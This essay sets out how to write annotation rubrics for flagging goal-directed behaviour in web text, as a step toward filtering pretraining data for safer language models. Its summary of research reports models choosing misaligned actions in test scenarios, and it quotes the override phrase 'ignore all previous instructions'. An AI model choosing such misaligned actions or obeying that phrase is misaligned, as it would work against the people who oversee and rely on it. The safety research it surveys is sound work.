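# Labelling web text for goal-directed behaviour: annotation guidelines and agreement between annotators

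## Why anyone would label web text for goal pursuit

Labelling web text for goal-directed behaviour means deciding whether each piece of text shows an agent choosing actions to reach a goal. The working term here for such a piece is "goal-directed demonstration", as there is no accepted one. The agent may be a person, a company or a machine, so a climber's memoir and the log of a program booking a flight could both qualify.

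People label web text for goal pursuit because some proposals for safer AI would remove demonstrations of goal-directed behaviour from the text that language models learn from. The hope is that a model trained this way would still know a great deal about the world but be less likely to act as an agent with its own aims. Web collections are far too large for people to find all of this text by reading, so they label a sample and use it to train a program that labels the rest.

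A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, developers train it to improve its predictions on hundreds of billions of tokens or more, most of them from the web. Post-training then uses far fewer examples to make the model follow instructions and decline some requests. Prediction is the only goal in the pretraining objective, so it isn't obvious why a model should learn anything about pursuing goals.

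Andreas (2022) gave an early answer in *Language Models as Agent Models*. People mostly write web pages to get something done, so a good guess at what the author believes and wants helps to predict the next sentence. Training should therefore push a model to make such guesses and use them when it generates text. Andreas tested this on a toy encyclopedia with three types of author. The first believed one set of propositions, the second believed another, and the third believed both sets, including the contradictions between them. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles without labelling the articles by author type. A linear model could identify the author type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When he set the starting state to the average for the first type, the network generated that type's propositions 89% of the time.

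The toy authors had beliefs but no goals, so the experiment supports the mechanism better than it supports the worry. A newer experiment tested demonstrations in particular. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of several models on synthetic documents about a fictional shipping office, whose dispatchers follow a charter of seven clauses. Later fine-tuning (further training on a small set of task examples) covered only five of the clauses. On the other two, the larger model followed the charter 53% of the time, against 19% for a control model that had never seen the charter documents. The team then replaced the documents that showed dispatchers obeying those two clauses with the same amount of text that only described the behaviour, and the gain shrank in both models they tested. Demonstrations seem to have an effect that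 descriptions lack, which is a reason to look for demonstrations and not for every mention of a goal. The experiment added text, though, so it doesn't show whether removing demonstrations from ordinary web text has the opposite effect.

### From written rules to a trained model

The work starts with a rubric, the written rules and examples for choosing labels. Annotators, who may be people or language models prompted with the rubric, use it to label a sample of documents. A classifier, usually a small model that needs little compute, is trained on this sample and then scores every document in the collection. The developer picks a threshold and removes text that scores above it, either as whole documents or token by token, as in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026). The developer then trains a new model on the remaining text and compares it with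 an otherwise identical model trained on the unfiltered text.

Mistakes at one step of this chain affect every later step. If the rubric leaves open whether a recipe counts as goal pursuit, annotators will disagree about recipes, the classifier will learn an arbitrary distinction between them, and no one will be able to identify the cause from the final benchmark score. The later steps are also the expensive ones. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) put the cost of a single model of 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, at about $35,000. A second round of labelling on a few hundred documents will usually cost much less.

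Suppose a sample holds 1,000 web pages, and 200 of them contain a goal-directed demonstration. The prevalence of the label, the share of pages to which it truly applies, is 20%. A classifier flags 250 pages, of which 150 contain a demonstration. Its precision (the share of flagged pages that contain a demonstration) is 60%, and its recall (the share of pages containing a demonstration that it flags) is 75%. A developer who deletes the flagged pages wrongly removes 100 pages and leaves in 50 that contain a demonstration.

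All of that arithmetic depends on somebody knowing which 200 pages are the right ones. A label is reliable if repeated labelling gives the same result, and valid if it captures what its designers want it to capture. A label can be reliable without being valid. If a rubric told annotators to flag every page containing the word "goal", for example, their labels would be almost perfectly reliable, but they would flag a football league table with a column for goal difference and miss a burglar's account of how he chose a house.

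### What filtering has achieved so far

The best-documented filters target topics. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed text related to biological weapons. A language model listed telltale terms from 24,453 specialist documents, and the stricter filter dropped every document containing at least two of them, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Models trained on the rest did much worse on proxy questions for dangerous biological knowledge, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted relearning the material during up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biothreat-related text.

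In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. The model's accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over chance. Harmless abilities showed no significant drop.

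The Anthropic study also illustrates a validity problem. The team had no labelled documents, so they scored their classifiers on synthetic ones. A large language model prompted with a written definition of harm scored highest, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.96. But when they added it as a second step behind their fine-tuned classifier and trained a model on the result, the model's score on harmful questions rose slightly. Chen and colleagues suspect that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones. They also suggest that the definition of harm has nuances that a prompt conveys badly and labelled examples convey better. If that holds for weapons, I expect it to hold at least as strongly for goal pursuit.

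Tice and colleagues studied something closer to behaviour. They hypothesised that a model trained on a lot of text about badly behaved AI learns to predict bad behaviour from itself when a prompt tells it that it is an AI. Their blocklist for text about AI and fiction about hostile intelligent machines flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. They also generated synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and takes either the good or the bad option, and added these to unfiltered data at about 1% of tokens. They then tested each resulting model on 4,174 questions that offer one aligned and one misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered scenarios similar to those in the questions drawn from articles, but the team generated none for the questions drawn from a textbook.

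| Training data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Part of the filter's effect outlasted post-training. On the textbook questions, with a prompt saying only that the model is an AI assistant, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 39% of the time after post-training, and the filtered one 26%. Adding good examples helped much more, bringing the rate to 10% on the same test. Tice and colleagues point out that many of the added documents show an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, whereas the filtered model had hardly read about such situations. An AI that weighs two actions and picks one for a reason closely fits the label of goal-directed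 behaviour, so a thorough filter for such behaviour would probably delete much of the text that helped most here.

These results also don't directly address goal pursuit. The blocklist removed discussion of AI but left in stories about people pursuing goals, such as scheming for an inheritance. The questions were single-turn choices between two options, and the models were much less capable than frontier models.

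It is not yet clear whether filtering can shape tendencies as durably as it removes knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that it cannot, because precise facts come from a small subset of documents that a filter can remove, while a propensity such as toxicity needs no precise knowledge and can emerge without those documents. The drop from 45% to 31% is some evidence against a strong version of that view. But Baines and colleagues found that a motive instilled before fine-tuning can be very fragile. Their charter-trained model followed the charter in 90% of test cases after fine-tuning on 8,192 examples that fitted both the charter and a rival motive, profit. When 164 of the 8,192 examples favoured profit outright, the figure was 13%. They added a motive rather than filtering one out, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it suggests that a developer who filters the pretraining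 text and then fine-tunes on agentic tasks should not count on the filter's effect surviving.

### Why goal pursuit is harder to label than a topic

A topic such as pathogens has its own vocabulary, and a document that uses none of those words is very unlikely to teach the subject. A string search can therefore clear most of the collection. In *Deep Ignorance*, it passed 91.58% of pretraining documents without further review. Experts had also already assembled dangerous-biology texts that could supply the search terms, and a set of exam questions that could be used to check the outcome.

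Text about AI is a little harder. The blocklist in *Alignment Pretraining* flagged any document containing "Skynet", but flagged one containing a word like "robot" only if a negative term such as "manipulates" also appeared. Tice and colleagues labelled 529 documents themselves and adjusted the list until it caught all 230 that depicted misaligned AI or something like it, while removing less than 10% of the training data. They deliberately put recall before precision, and one of the flagged documents is a podcast transcript that mostly advertises a course on professional networking. Because they fitted the list to those 230 documents, catching all of them gives no independent estimate of recall on the open web.

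Goal pursuit is a way of behaving, so it can appear in text on any topic, including chess commentaries, divorce memoirs and bug reports. Words such as "want" and "plan" are a poor guide to it, since "she checked the street, then moved the ladder to the second window" describes goal pursuit without using either. Annotators have to infer the goal from what the agent does, and two careful annotators may reach different conclusions.

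The prevalence of goal pursuit makes this problem worse. The topic filters above could be crude because even a crude filter removed less than a tenth of the data. Nobody seems to have measured how much web text shows goal pursuit, but the share is surely much larger than that of text about pathogens, and a filter that sacrificed precision for recall could remove a large part of the collection. For future work, Chen and colleagues suggest the more modest target of research papers that describe how an AI could scheme or deceive, and documents that encourage it to. The research papers are still defined by topic, which makes them easier to label.

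### The nearest labels that exist

A short search found no published dataset that labels web documents for goal-directed demonstrations, but it was too limited to rule one out. The evidence on labelling them therefore comes from similar labels, and the closest was made for the opposite purpose, to add agent-like text to a model's training. For *Hephaestus*, Jiang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) gathered web pages that resembled software documentation and records of agents' actions, then had the language model Claude 3 Sonnet sort 71,473 samples into "agent" and "general". It labelled 37,714 of them, slightly over half, as "agent". Because the team had already selected the pages for resemblance, this share doesn't estimate how common such text is on the web.

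Their definition covers text that describes "a sequence of actions or steps to achieve a goal", which is very close to goal pursuit, but it also covers any documentation of a tool or program, whether or not anyone in it is trying to do anything. Their examples of good finds include a craft tutorial on building a toy kitchen out of cardboard and the calendar section of a tablet manual. The labelling prompt's model case of "general" text is a blog post by someone who bought a slow cooker and intends to use it for a cooking club. By the working definition above, that post describes an agent pursuing a goal at least as clearly as the tablet manual does.

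The team then trained a small classifier on these labels and used it to cut about 200 billion tokens to 80 billion. On 20,000 test samples, it had a precision of 83.42% and a recall of 91.33%. Claude 3 Sonnet also labelled the test samples, so these figures measure how well the classifier copies Claude, not whether a person using the same rubric would agree with either model. In one error that the team report, the classifier put a radio station's instructions for listening online in the agent group, probably because of the technical terms.

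DesireDB, the dataset used in *Modelling Protagonist Goals and Desires in First-Person Narrative* (2017), contains passages from personal blogs in which the narrator states a desire. It was built for predicting whether the desire comes true. The goals belong to real people and appear in ordinary web text, so DesireDB is closer to this task than software manuals are. But the passages were chosen for expressions such as "want" and "hope", so an annotator who learned the label from them would have little practice with cases like the woman and her ladder.

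## Deciding what counts as a goal-directed demonstration

The working definition, text that shows an agent choosing actions to reach a goal, is too loose to give to annotators. They need criteria they can check against the words on a page.

Research on goal-directedness in AI systems has produced several definitions of the term. Most assume that an observer can experiment on the agent, for example by moving the goal and watching what the agent does next. Annotators can't do this with a character in a blog post. The definitions can still help annotators decide what evidence to look for, but none can be used as a test without being adapted.

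### Definitions built for machines

Much of this research starts from the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) described a chess computer too complex for anyone to predict from its program. An opponent's best hope of predicting its moves is to assume that it has certain information and goals, and work out the most rational move given both. Dennett called this the intentional stance. He contrasted it with the design stance, in which the observer predicts that a thing will work as designed, and the physical stance, in which the observer predicts its behaviour from the laws of physics.

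The intentional stance is hard to use in a rubric because it works for so many things. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) applied it to people, most other mammals, clams, thermostats and even lightning, which an electrician had told him "always wants to find the best way to ground". An annotator who flagged text about anything whose behaviour makes sense in terms of goals would have to flag gardening advice about apple trees that are "cautious" about blossoming too early.

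In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned Dennett's idea into a numerical measure. They start with a candidate goal, written as a score for each possible outcome. They then model agents that pursue this goal at every level of competence but otherwise behave as randomly as possible, and pick the level that best predicts what the real agent does. The measure is how much better this level predicts the agent's behaviour than assuming it acts at random. Suppose a mouse must go left or right to reach a piece of cheese. If it always goes towards the cheese, it scores 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the maximum for one choice between two options. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, it scores 0.19, and if it chooses at random, it scores 0.

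Two properties of this measure also apply to text. An agent scores zero for any goal that its actions can't affect, so a football fan watching at home isn't pursuing a win for his team, however badly he wants one. And success at an easy goal is weak evidence of pursuit. As MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid world, an optimal agent's score for pursuing it fell, because more ways of behaving would have done well.

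LawZero, which is trying to build an AI without goals of its own, has a simpler definition. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues call an agent goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess engine qualifies because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns only to match its data doesn't qualify, but it would if its designers gave double weight to one of the classes. They add that having a goal requires a choice between that goal and plausible alternatives. They treat goal-directedness as one part of agency, alongside intelligence and affordances (the actions open to a system). Annotators who looked for preference alone would flag a diary entry that consisted of "I'd rather live by the sea", because the definition doesn't require the means to act on a preference.

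Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They wanted to separate trying from succeeding. They first test a model on the parts of a task to find out what it is capable of, and then calculate:

goal-directedness = (actual score − score of random behaviour) ÷ (best score its capabilities allow − score of random behaviour)

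Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives 14 cm on average. The model can measure blocks well enough to reach 18 cm, but it builds only 16 cm because it measures each block only once. Its goal-directedness is the 2 cm it gained over random choice divided by the 4 cm it could have gained, or 0.5. A less capable model that could reach only 16 cm, and did, would score 1.

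### Why the usual tests don't work on a page

These measures compare what an agent did with what it, or some other agent, would have done otherwise. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) show that this comparison matters in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate small grid mazes to a goal square. In one version a locked door blocked the route, and the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. They also rotated and reflected mazes and found no significant change in performance, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to a particular layout.

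If a single run of the locked-door maze were written up as a story, a reader would see an agent pick up a key and open a door, and would reasonably conclude that it took the key in order to open the door. That is probably right, but the agent may also be drawn to keys in general. Arghal and colleagues could check by removing the door, which a reader can't do. A reader also has no access to the model's internal activity. Arghal and colleagues decoded it in the "representational" half of their study and found a rough map of the maze with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal.

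MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure has the same limit. They can't compute it from observational data alone, because the calculation requires running other behaviours in the same environment. A web page usually records one course of events in one environment, so annotators have to infer the goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, even with experiments. In one of their examples, two mice compete for the same cheese. If one walks away, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell, and the other can't tell which without a theory of how the first mouse reasons about it. They also question whether anyone could identify an agent's exact goal. A tennis player who wants to win the match and one who wants to win it within an hour may play the same shots for most of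 the match, and some more specific goal will always fit the behaviour equally well.

In *True Believers*, Dennett called belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", but held that an observer can discern it only by taking the intentional stance and can confirm it only by seeing how well the stance predicts. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes the intentional stance more sceptically, as roughly the claim that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent.

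This dispute matters less for labelling because annotators only have to establish what a passage depicts, not what the agent really wanted. If a politician's memoir describes him running for office to serve the public, the passage shows goal pursuit even if he did it for the money. Annotators also don't need to agree on how specific the goal was if the label records only whether there is one. But Rajcic and Søgaard's argument still implies that part of any agreement between annotators will come from conventions in the rubric, so its designers should choose those conventions deliberately.

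### Five components to look for

Here is a passage with everything a rubric could ask for:

"Elsa wanted to be in Bergen by nightfall. The ferry wasn't running, so she drove over the mountain, and at eight she checked into her hotel."

The example has an agent (Elsa), a goal (reaching Bergen by nightfall), an action chosen for that goal (driving over the mountain), a response to an obstacle (changing her route when there is no ferry) and an outcome (arriving at the hotel at eight). Most real passages lack at least one of these, so rubric designers have to decide which to require.

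A passage shows an agent if it mentions a person, group, animal or program that could have done something else. Requiring an agent excludes much science writing that uses "in order to" where nothing makes a choice, such as a textbook sentence about a plant closing its pores in order to save water. The drawback is that writers often leave the agent out. A laboratory report may mention heating the samples "to kill the bacteria" without naming anyone who did it. A sensible compromise is to accept an unnamed agent when only a person, an organisation or a program acting for either could have performed the action.

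Goals are easiest to label when someone states them. Dennett called a person's freely given word the best evidence of what they want, and observed that nobody could attribute a desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette and a half bottle of white Burgundy to someone who hadn't asked for them. Annotators who accept only stated goals will probably agree more often, but they will miss goals that are shown only through actions, as when a woman checks the street and moves her ladder to a second window. If they accept any goal they can imagine, they will find one everywhere. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a mouse in a maze with no cheese, whose wandering is indistinguishable from a search for cheese. Similarly, a character who wanders around town for an afternoon could be looking for something or just walking.

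The point about easy goals suggests a rule for the cases in between: annotators can infer an unstated goal when the actions would be an odd coincidence without it. LawZero's technical paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), similarly describes the behavioural signature of intention as an agent reliably producing an outcome that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach. People rarely check a street and then move a ladder to a window for no reason, but a man might walk into his kitchen for almost any reason or none. The rule is weaker for text than for experiments, because "reliably" implies repetition and a story usually describes an event that happens once.

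A goal-directed demonstration must include an action, because an agent can have a goal without pursuing it. A rubric that didn't require action would also cover wishes, New Year's resolutions and company mission statements. The evidence in the text is a link between what the agent does and what it wants, shown by words like "so" and "instead" or by an order of events that makes sense only as means to an end. Everitt and colleagues draw on a distinction from psychology between habitual behaviour, which is automatic and relatively insensitive to the value of its result, and goal-directed behaviour, which selects actions by their outcomes. "He brushed his teeth and went to bed" probably describes habit.

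For most purposes, a discernible link between action and goal should be enough for annotators to label a text as goal-directed. If they require visible deliberation, with the agent comparing options, they will label the clearest cases but miss most skilled work. They will also miss many logs in which a program lists the commands it ran without giving reasons, which are closer than almost any other text to what a developer of AI agents might want to filter. Goal-directed behaviour is hard to identify even in live experiments. Everitt and colleagues counted how many times a model measured a block before answering, as a sign of persistence, but warned that a model can repeat a measurement because it is stuck in a loop.

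A response to an obstacle is the closest a text comes to an experiment, because the situation changes and the agent changes what it does, but the goal stays the same. Before the ferry fails, Elsa might be going to Bergen or might just like ferries. After she drives over the mountain, the second explanation is much less plausible. Everitt and colleagues used the same idea in a test where a model has to stack 15 blocks and the tower collapses at a set height. They treat the choice to start again as a natural sign of goal-directedness. In another task, they replaced each action with a random one 20% of the time, so the model had to notice and recover.

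Requiring obstacles would raise precision, since few passages meet this requirement by accident. It would also exclude every pursuit that goes smoothly, such as the log of a program that books a flight at the first attempt. An optional mark for obstacles is more useful, since it separates strong cases from ordinary ones. A developer could then filter only the strong cases if the full label covers too much of the collection.

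Outcomes are the easiest component to spot but the least informative. Requiring an outcome would give annotators complete episodes with a clear end. But it would exclude diaries, plans in progress and unfinished stories, and it would make annotators more likely to confuse pursuing a goal with achieving it. Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, an agent can be fully goal-directed at a task it fails. For example, a climber who turns back 100 metres below the summit has still pursued the goal of reaching it.

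All this favours requiring an agent, a goal and an action, and recording the obstacle and the outcome when they appear. No published rubric seems to use exactly this set. The choice rests on definitions made for other purposes, so a designer should test it on real pages before relying on it.

### Demonstration, instruction, report and discussion

The same journey can appear on the web in several forms, and only one of them shows somebody choosing.

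| Form | Example | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The ferry wasn't running, so Elsa drove over the mountain to reach Bergen by nightfall. | An agent acting for a goal |
| Instruction | To reach Bergen when the ferry isn't running, drive over the mountain. | A plan, with nobody carrying it out |
| Report | Elsa reached Bergen at eight. | A result, without the choices behind it |
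| Discussion | People who set a deadline for a journey take more risks on the road. | A claim about goals in general |

The best evidence is for demonstrations, and comes from Baines and colleagues' experiment with the fictional dispatchers. Some demonstrations are valuable, such as Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI, which is the argument against flagging them all. A developer may therefore want to label such documents as demonstrations but still keep them.

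Instructions are the hardest form to classify. They contain a goal and ordered steps towards it, so a model could learn from them which actions achieve which goals. Someone can also turn an instruction into a demonstration by changing "drive" to "she drove". Jiang and colleagues included software documentation and tutorials when they collected text to make a model more agent-like. But nobody in an instruction chooses anything, and so much of the web's practical knowledge is written as instructions that deleting every manual would lose a lot of it for an uncertain gain. Baines and colleagues compared demonstrations with descriptions, but their result doesn't show which group instructions belong in.

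Reports are weaker candidates for goal-directed demonstrations because they often leave out the actions behind an outcome. If annotators counted every report whose choices a reader could reconstruct, they would have to include election results, obituaries and much sports coverage, and guess at actions they can't see. A simple check is whether the annotator can point to an action in the text and to the goal it served. "The airline cut its fares to drive out a rival" passes, even in a news report, while "The airline's profits rose 4%" fails.

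Discussion usually contains no agent, which is a good reason to leave it out. There is some evidence that it still affects model behaviour. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* cites a finding by Anthropic that training on text that mentions undesirable behaviour makes a model more likely to reproduce it. In Tice and colleagues' study, the material whose removal reduced misaligned choices also included discussion of AI. But a topic label can catch that kind of text with less effort, and merging it with demonstrations would produce a label with two meanings. If filtering on that label then changed the model's behaviour, nobody would know which kind of text had caused the change.

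Annotators should record the form of a passage separately from whether it shows goal pursuit. This takes extra time, and they will sometimes disagree about the form, but a developer who later decides that instructions matter can then change the filter without paying for another round of labelling.

### Whose goals count

Characters are the easy case, and it shouldn't matter whether they are real. A language model learns from a novel and a biography in the same way, and the fictional dispatchers in Baines and colleagues' documents influenced a model. Narrators who describe their own past actions count by the same criteria as characters, so a memoirist who explains how she got a visa is an agent.

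Companies and governments plan, compete and change course, and writers routinely explain their behaviour by their aims. "The firm opened a second plant to undercut its rival" has an agent, a goal and an action. The objections to including organisations are practical. The motive is often the journalist's guess, though this matters little if the label concerns what the text depicts. Business and political news is also full of such sentences, which may matter a lot, depending on how much news the developer can do without. It's therefore worth recording what kind of agent each passage contains.

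Annotators need a rule for which descriptions of animals count as goal-directed. In Dennett's example, anyone who sees a mouse with a cat at one hole and cheese at another can predict where it will go. A description of a fox circling a henhouse and trying each loose board also shows an animal fitting means to ends, and there is no obvious reason a model would learn less from the fox than from a burglar. But the intentional stance also extends to clams and thermostats, whose behaviour can be predicted just as well from a description of the mechanism. Annotators could ask whether the passage presents the creature as choosing between courses of action or as responding in a fixed way to a stimulus. The fox would count, but a clam that shuts its shell when touched would not, unless the passage presents it as choosing, as in a cartoon where a clam is planning its escape from a restaurant.

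The remaining candidate is the author. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that people write in order to persuade, entertain or coordinate, and that a model trained on their text learns "the patterns by which agents pursue their goals through language". Andreas's argument that models learn to infer what authors want supports the same conclusion. On this view, a product description written to sell a blender demonstrates goal pursuit as much as Elsa's drive does, and so does nearly everything else on the web. Prevalence would approach 100%, and filtering out goal-directed text would leave almost nothing to train on.

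LawZero responds to the problem by changing how the data represents text, without deleting the text. Bengio and colleagues sort every record into one of two kinds. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. Everything else is a communication act, a record that a particular source uttered particular words, with the place and date. For example, the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards stays in the data as a statement published on the Flat Earth Society's website in 2025, and the model has to estimate the probability that it is true. *The Case for Scientist AI* extends the treatment to commands. LawZero's proposed model would treat "ignore all previous instructions" only as evidence that someone wrote those words.

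A tenant might write on a forum, "I told my landlord I was moving out so that he'd lower the rent." LawZero's scheme would keep the post as a record of what the tenant wrote and leave the model to infer the tenant's aim, because Bengio and colleagues class intentions as unobservable. They hope the model will learn to explain the bluff without learning to bluff. Filtering is cruder, because if annotators flag the post and the developer removes it, the model also loses whatever the post could have taught it about rent and landlords.

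Sorting facts from communication acts takes little interpretation, since anything that isn't measured, computed or proven counts as a communication act by default. All four versions of Elsa's journey would normally go into that group, so the sorting can't replace a rubric for goal pursuit. LawZero doesn't need it to, because the model infers the goals, whereas a filter requires annotators to infer them first.

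LawZero's scheme is still a proposal. Bengio and colleagues specify what the sorting must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm. They assume that their model will favour factual explanations over imitation, and say this still needs empirical validation. The scheme also depends on training a new kind of model that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. A developer who trains an ordinary language model to predict the next token can't get the same protection by relabelling documents.

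A rubric for filtering should therefore ignore the author's purpose in writing, and count authors only when they appear in the text as agents, as the tenant does. Annotators who follow this rule will let through a phishing email that describes no one pursuing a goal, even though the email is itself an attempt to get something from its reader. Such text is a clear case of what worries Fornasiere and colleagues. A separate label for text in which the author is trying to make the reader do something would let a developer measure how much there is and decide what to do about it, without broadening the main label to cover the whole web.

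## Writing the rubric and settling borderline documents

To turn a list of components into a rubric, its designers have to decide whether annotators give opinions or follow rules, what form their answers take, how much text each answer covers, and what to do when the text leaves the answer open. Nobody seems to have tested these choices on goal pursuit. Most of the evidence comes from labelling hate speech, which people also understand in different ways, and some comes from the analysis of stories.

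### Opinions or rules

In descriptive annotation, annotators report their own judgement, and researchers keep their disagreements as data. In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply one written definition and set their own opinions aside. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) introduced the distinction in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* and ran an experiment to illustrate it.

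One study took 200 Twitter posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one over hate speech, and randomly divided 60 crowd workers into three groups of 20. One group gave their own opinions. Another received a two-part definition of hate speech, which required a post to be abusive and to target a protected group, or people for belonging to one. The third received detailed guidelines.

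| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a two-part definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance among more than two annotators, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. By this measure, the two-part definition produced no more agreement than asking annotators for their opinions, and both groups tended to disagree about the same posts. The working definition of a goal-directed demonstration is about as short, so annotators who receive nothing else will probably rely on their own idea of what a goal is.

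Agreement of 94% is impressive given that the researchers chose the posts for being contentious. Many people have strong views about what is hateful, and the guidelines stop them from acting on those views. Guidelines may help less with labelling goal pursuit, because hardly anyone has strong views about whether a text such as a recipe counts as pursuing a goal.

Prescriptive annotation is the better choice for a filter because a filter has to apply one definition to the whole collection. It also makes disagreements easier to act on, because either an annotator has misapplied the rules or the rules have a gap, and the designers can find out which. In descriptive annotation, a disagreement may be a mistake or a real difference of opinion, and Röttger and colleagues point out that the two are hard to tell apart. However, rules take a lot of work and never cover everything. The guidelines for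 Facebook's moderators, which a whistleblower shared in 2021, ran to 300 pages.

Descriptive annotation is still useful before the rubric exists. The designers can give a few people the working definition and a varied set of web pages, and see where those people disagree. If they agree about memoirs but disagree about recipes, the rubric needs a rule about recipes.

### One question or several

A developer filtering text must either keep or remove each piece, but annotators don't have to give yes/no labels. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Bhandari, 2023) describes yes/no labels as the traditional choice but favours schemes that capture more, such as a scale from 1 to 5. On a scale, annotators can put a borderline document in the middle.

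Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) used five-point scales in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, a study of how much storytelling there is in a 3-trillion-token collection. They wrote a description for every point. Their scale closest to goal pursuit is "cognition", which rates how central a character's thoughts, reasoning, goals and desires are to a passage. Their example of a 5 is a woman who keeps thinking about a problem but does nothing about it. A burglar who silently moves his ladder would score close to 1, because they instructed the annotating model to rate the text as written and not what it could infer.

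These scores suit a study of narrative, but they show why goal pursuit is awkward to grade. A high score could mean that the pursuit is obvious, that it takes up most of the document or that the annotator feels sure about it. Once a developer sets a threshold, small differences in score can also decide whether a document is kept. In *ARGUS* (2026), annotators rated agency in argumentative texts on a five-point scale and typically differed by less than half a point. Even with agreement this close, a filter that removes everything from 4 upwards would keep a text that averages 3.9 and remove one that averages 4.1.

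The alternative is to split the label into several narrower questions and derive the yes or no from the answers. In *Annotating for Hate Speech*, Assimakopoulos, Vella Muskat and colleagues (2020) compared this with a direct yes/no question while preparing MaNeCo, a collection of Maltese newspaper comments. They gave the same 15 comments to two groups of 12 people, mostly academics and students. One group decided whether each comment was hate speech under the definition in the Maltese Criminal Code.

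The other group answered questions that avoided the term:

- Is the attitude positive, negative or neutral?
- If it is negative, does it target an individual or a group, and which group?
- How does the comment express it (an insult, a stereotype, a threat and so on)?
- If it makes a suggestion, does the suggestion call for violence?

The researchers then inferred a yes/no label from the answers. They reasoned that a hateful comment would be negative, target a minority and contain a suggestion or a threat.

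Raw agreement was 76.8% for the direct question and 84.6% for the component questions. Assimakopoulos and colleagues report that Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.54 to 0.69, and Randolph's kappa, which assumes every label is equally likely by chance, from 0.48 to 0.58. These two sets of figures are probably swapped, because with two possible labels Randolph's kappa is twice the raw agreement minus one, which gives 0.54 and 0.69. Fleiss' kappa would then have risen only from 0.48 to 0.58.

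Either way, 15 comments is a very small sample. A move from an even split to unanimity on two or three of them would account for the whole gain. Some of the gain may also come from how the answers were combined, since annotators can disagree about whether a comment is an insult or a stereotype without changing its final label. They agreed much less about how a comment expressed its attitude than about the attitude itself or its target.

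*LMUnit* (2024) reports a similar result from a test in which fifteen experienced annotators chose between responses to 20 queries. Fleiss' kappa was 0.04 for those who simply picked a response, 0.52 for those who first answered targeted questions, and in between for those given general written criteria. This test was also small, and the questions seem to have been tailored to the queries, whereas a rubric for web text has to use the same questions on every page.

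The hardest decision remains after the label is split. In *A Decomposition-Based Approach for Evaluating and Analyzing Inter-Annotator Disagreement*, Levi, Rappoport and Shenhav (2022) reanalysed 2,209 sentences from news articles that annotators had marked for three plot elements: complication, resolution and success. Cohen's kappa, the equivalent measure for two annotators, was 0.70 for whether a sentence contained any plot element at all. Where annotators agreed on that, the average kappa for the individual elements was 0.83. Some of the improvement was inevitable, because the second calculation leaves out the sentences on which annotators had disagreed. For goal pursuit, the matching question is whether anyone in the text has a goal, so the rubric should give that question the most examples.

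Levi and colleagues also found that agreement can be much lower for labels that require an exact combination of elements. Kappa was only 0.35 for sentences with a complication and a success but no resolution. Agreement may also be low for a definition with many required components. Suppose two annotators agree 95% of the time on each of four questions, and their disagreements are independent. They will give the same four answers for only about 81% of documents. Their final labels will match more often than that, because a disagreement about one component doesn't affect the label when both annotators agree that another is missing.

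The wording of the rubric's components also matters. In *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used an established scoring scheme for children's stories that separates goals, attempts and outcomes mainly by grammar. For example, a dog "wanted to" eat some sausages (goal), "was grabbing" them (attempt) or "ate" them (outcome). Two trained annotators scored 64 spoken retellings, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85 for goals, 0.73 for attempts and 0.89 for outcomes. They knew the stories in advance, so web text will be harder. But a filter doesn't need to separate attempts from outcomes, so its rubric can avoid the hardest distinction by accepting both ongoing and completed actions.

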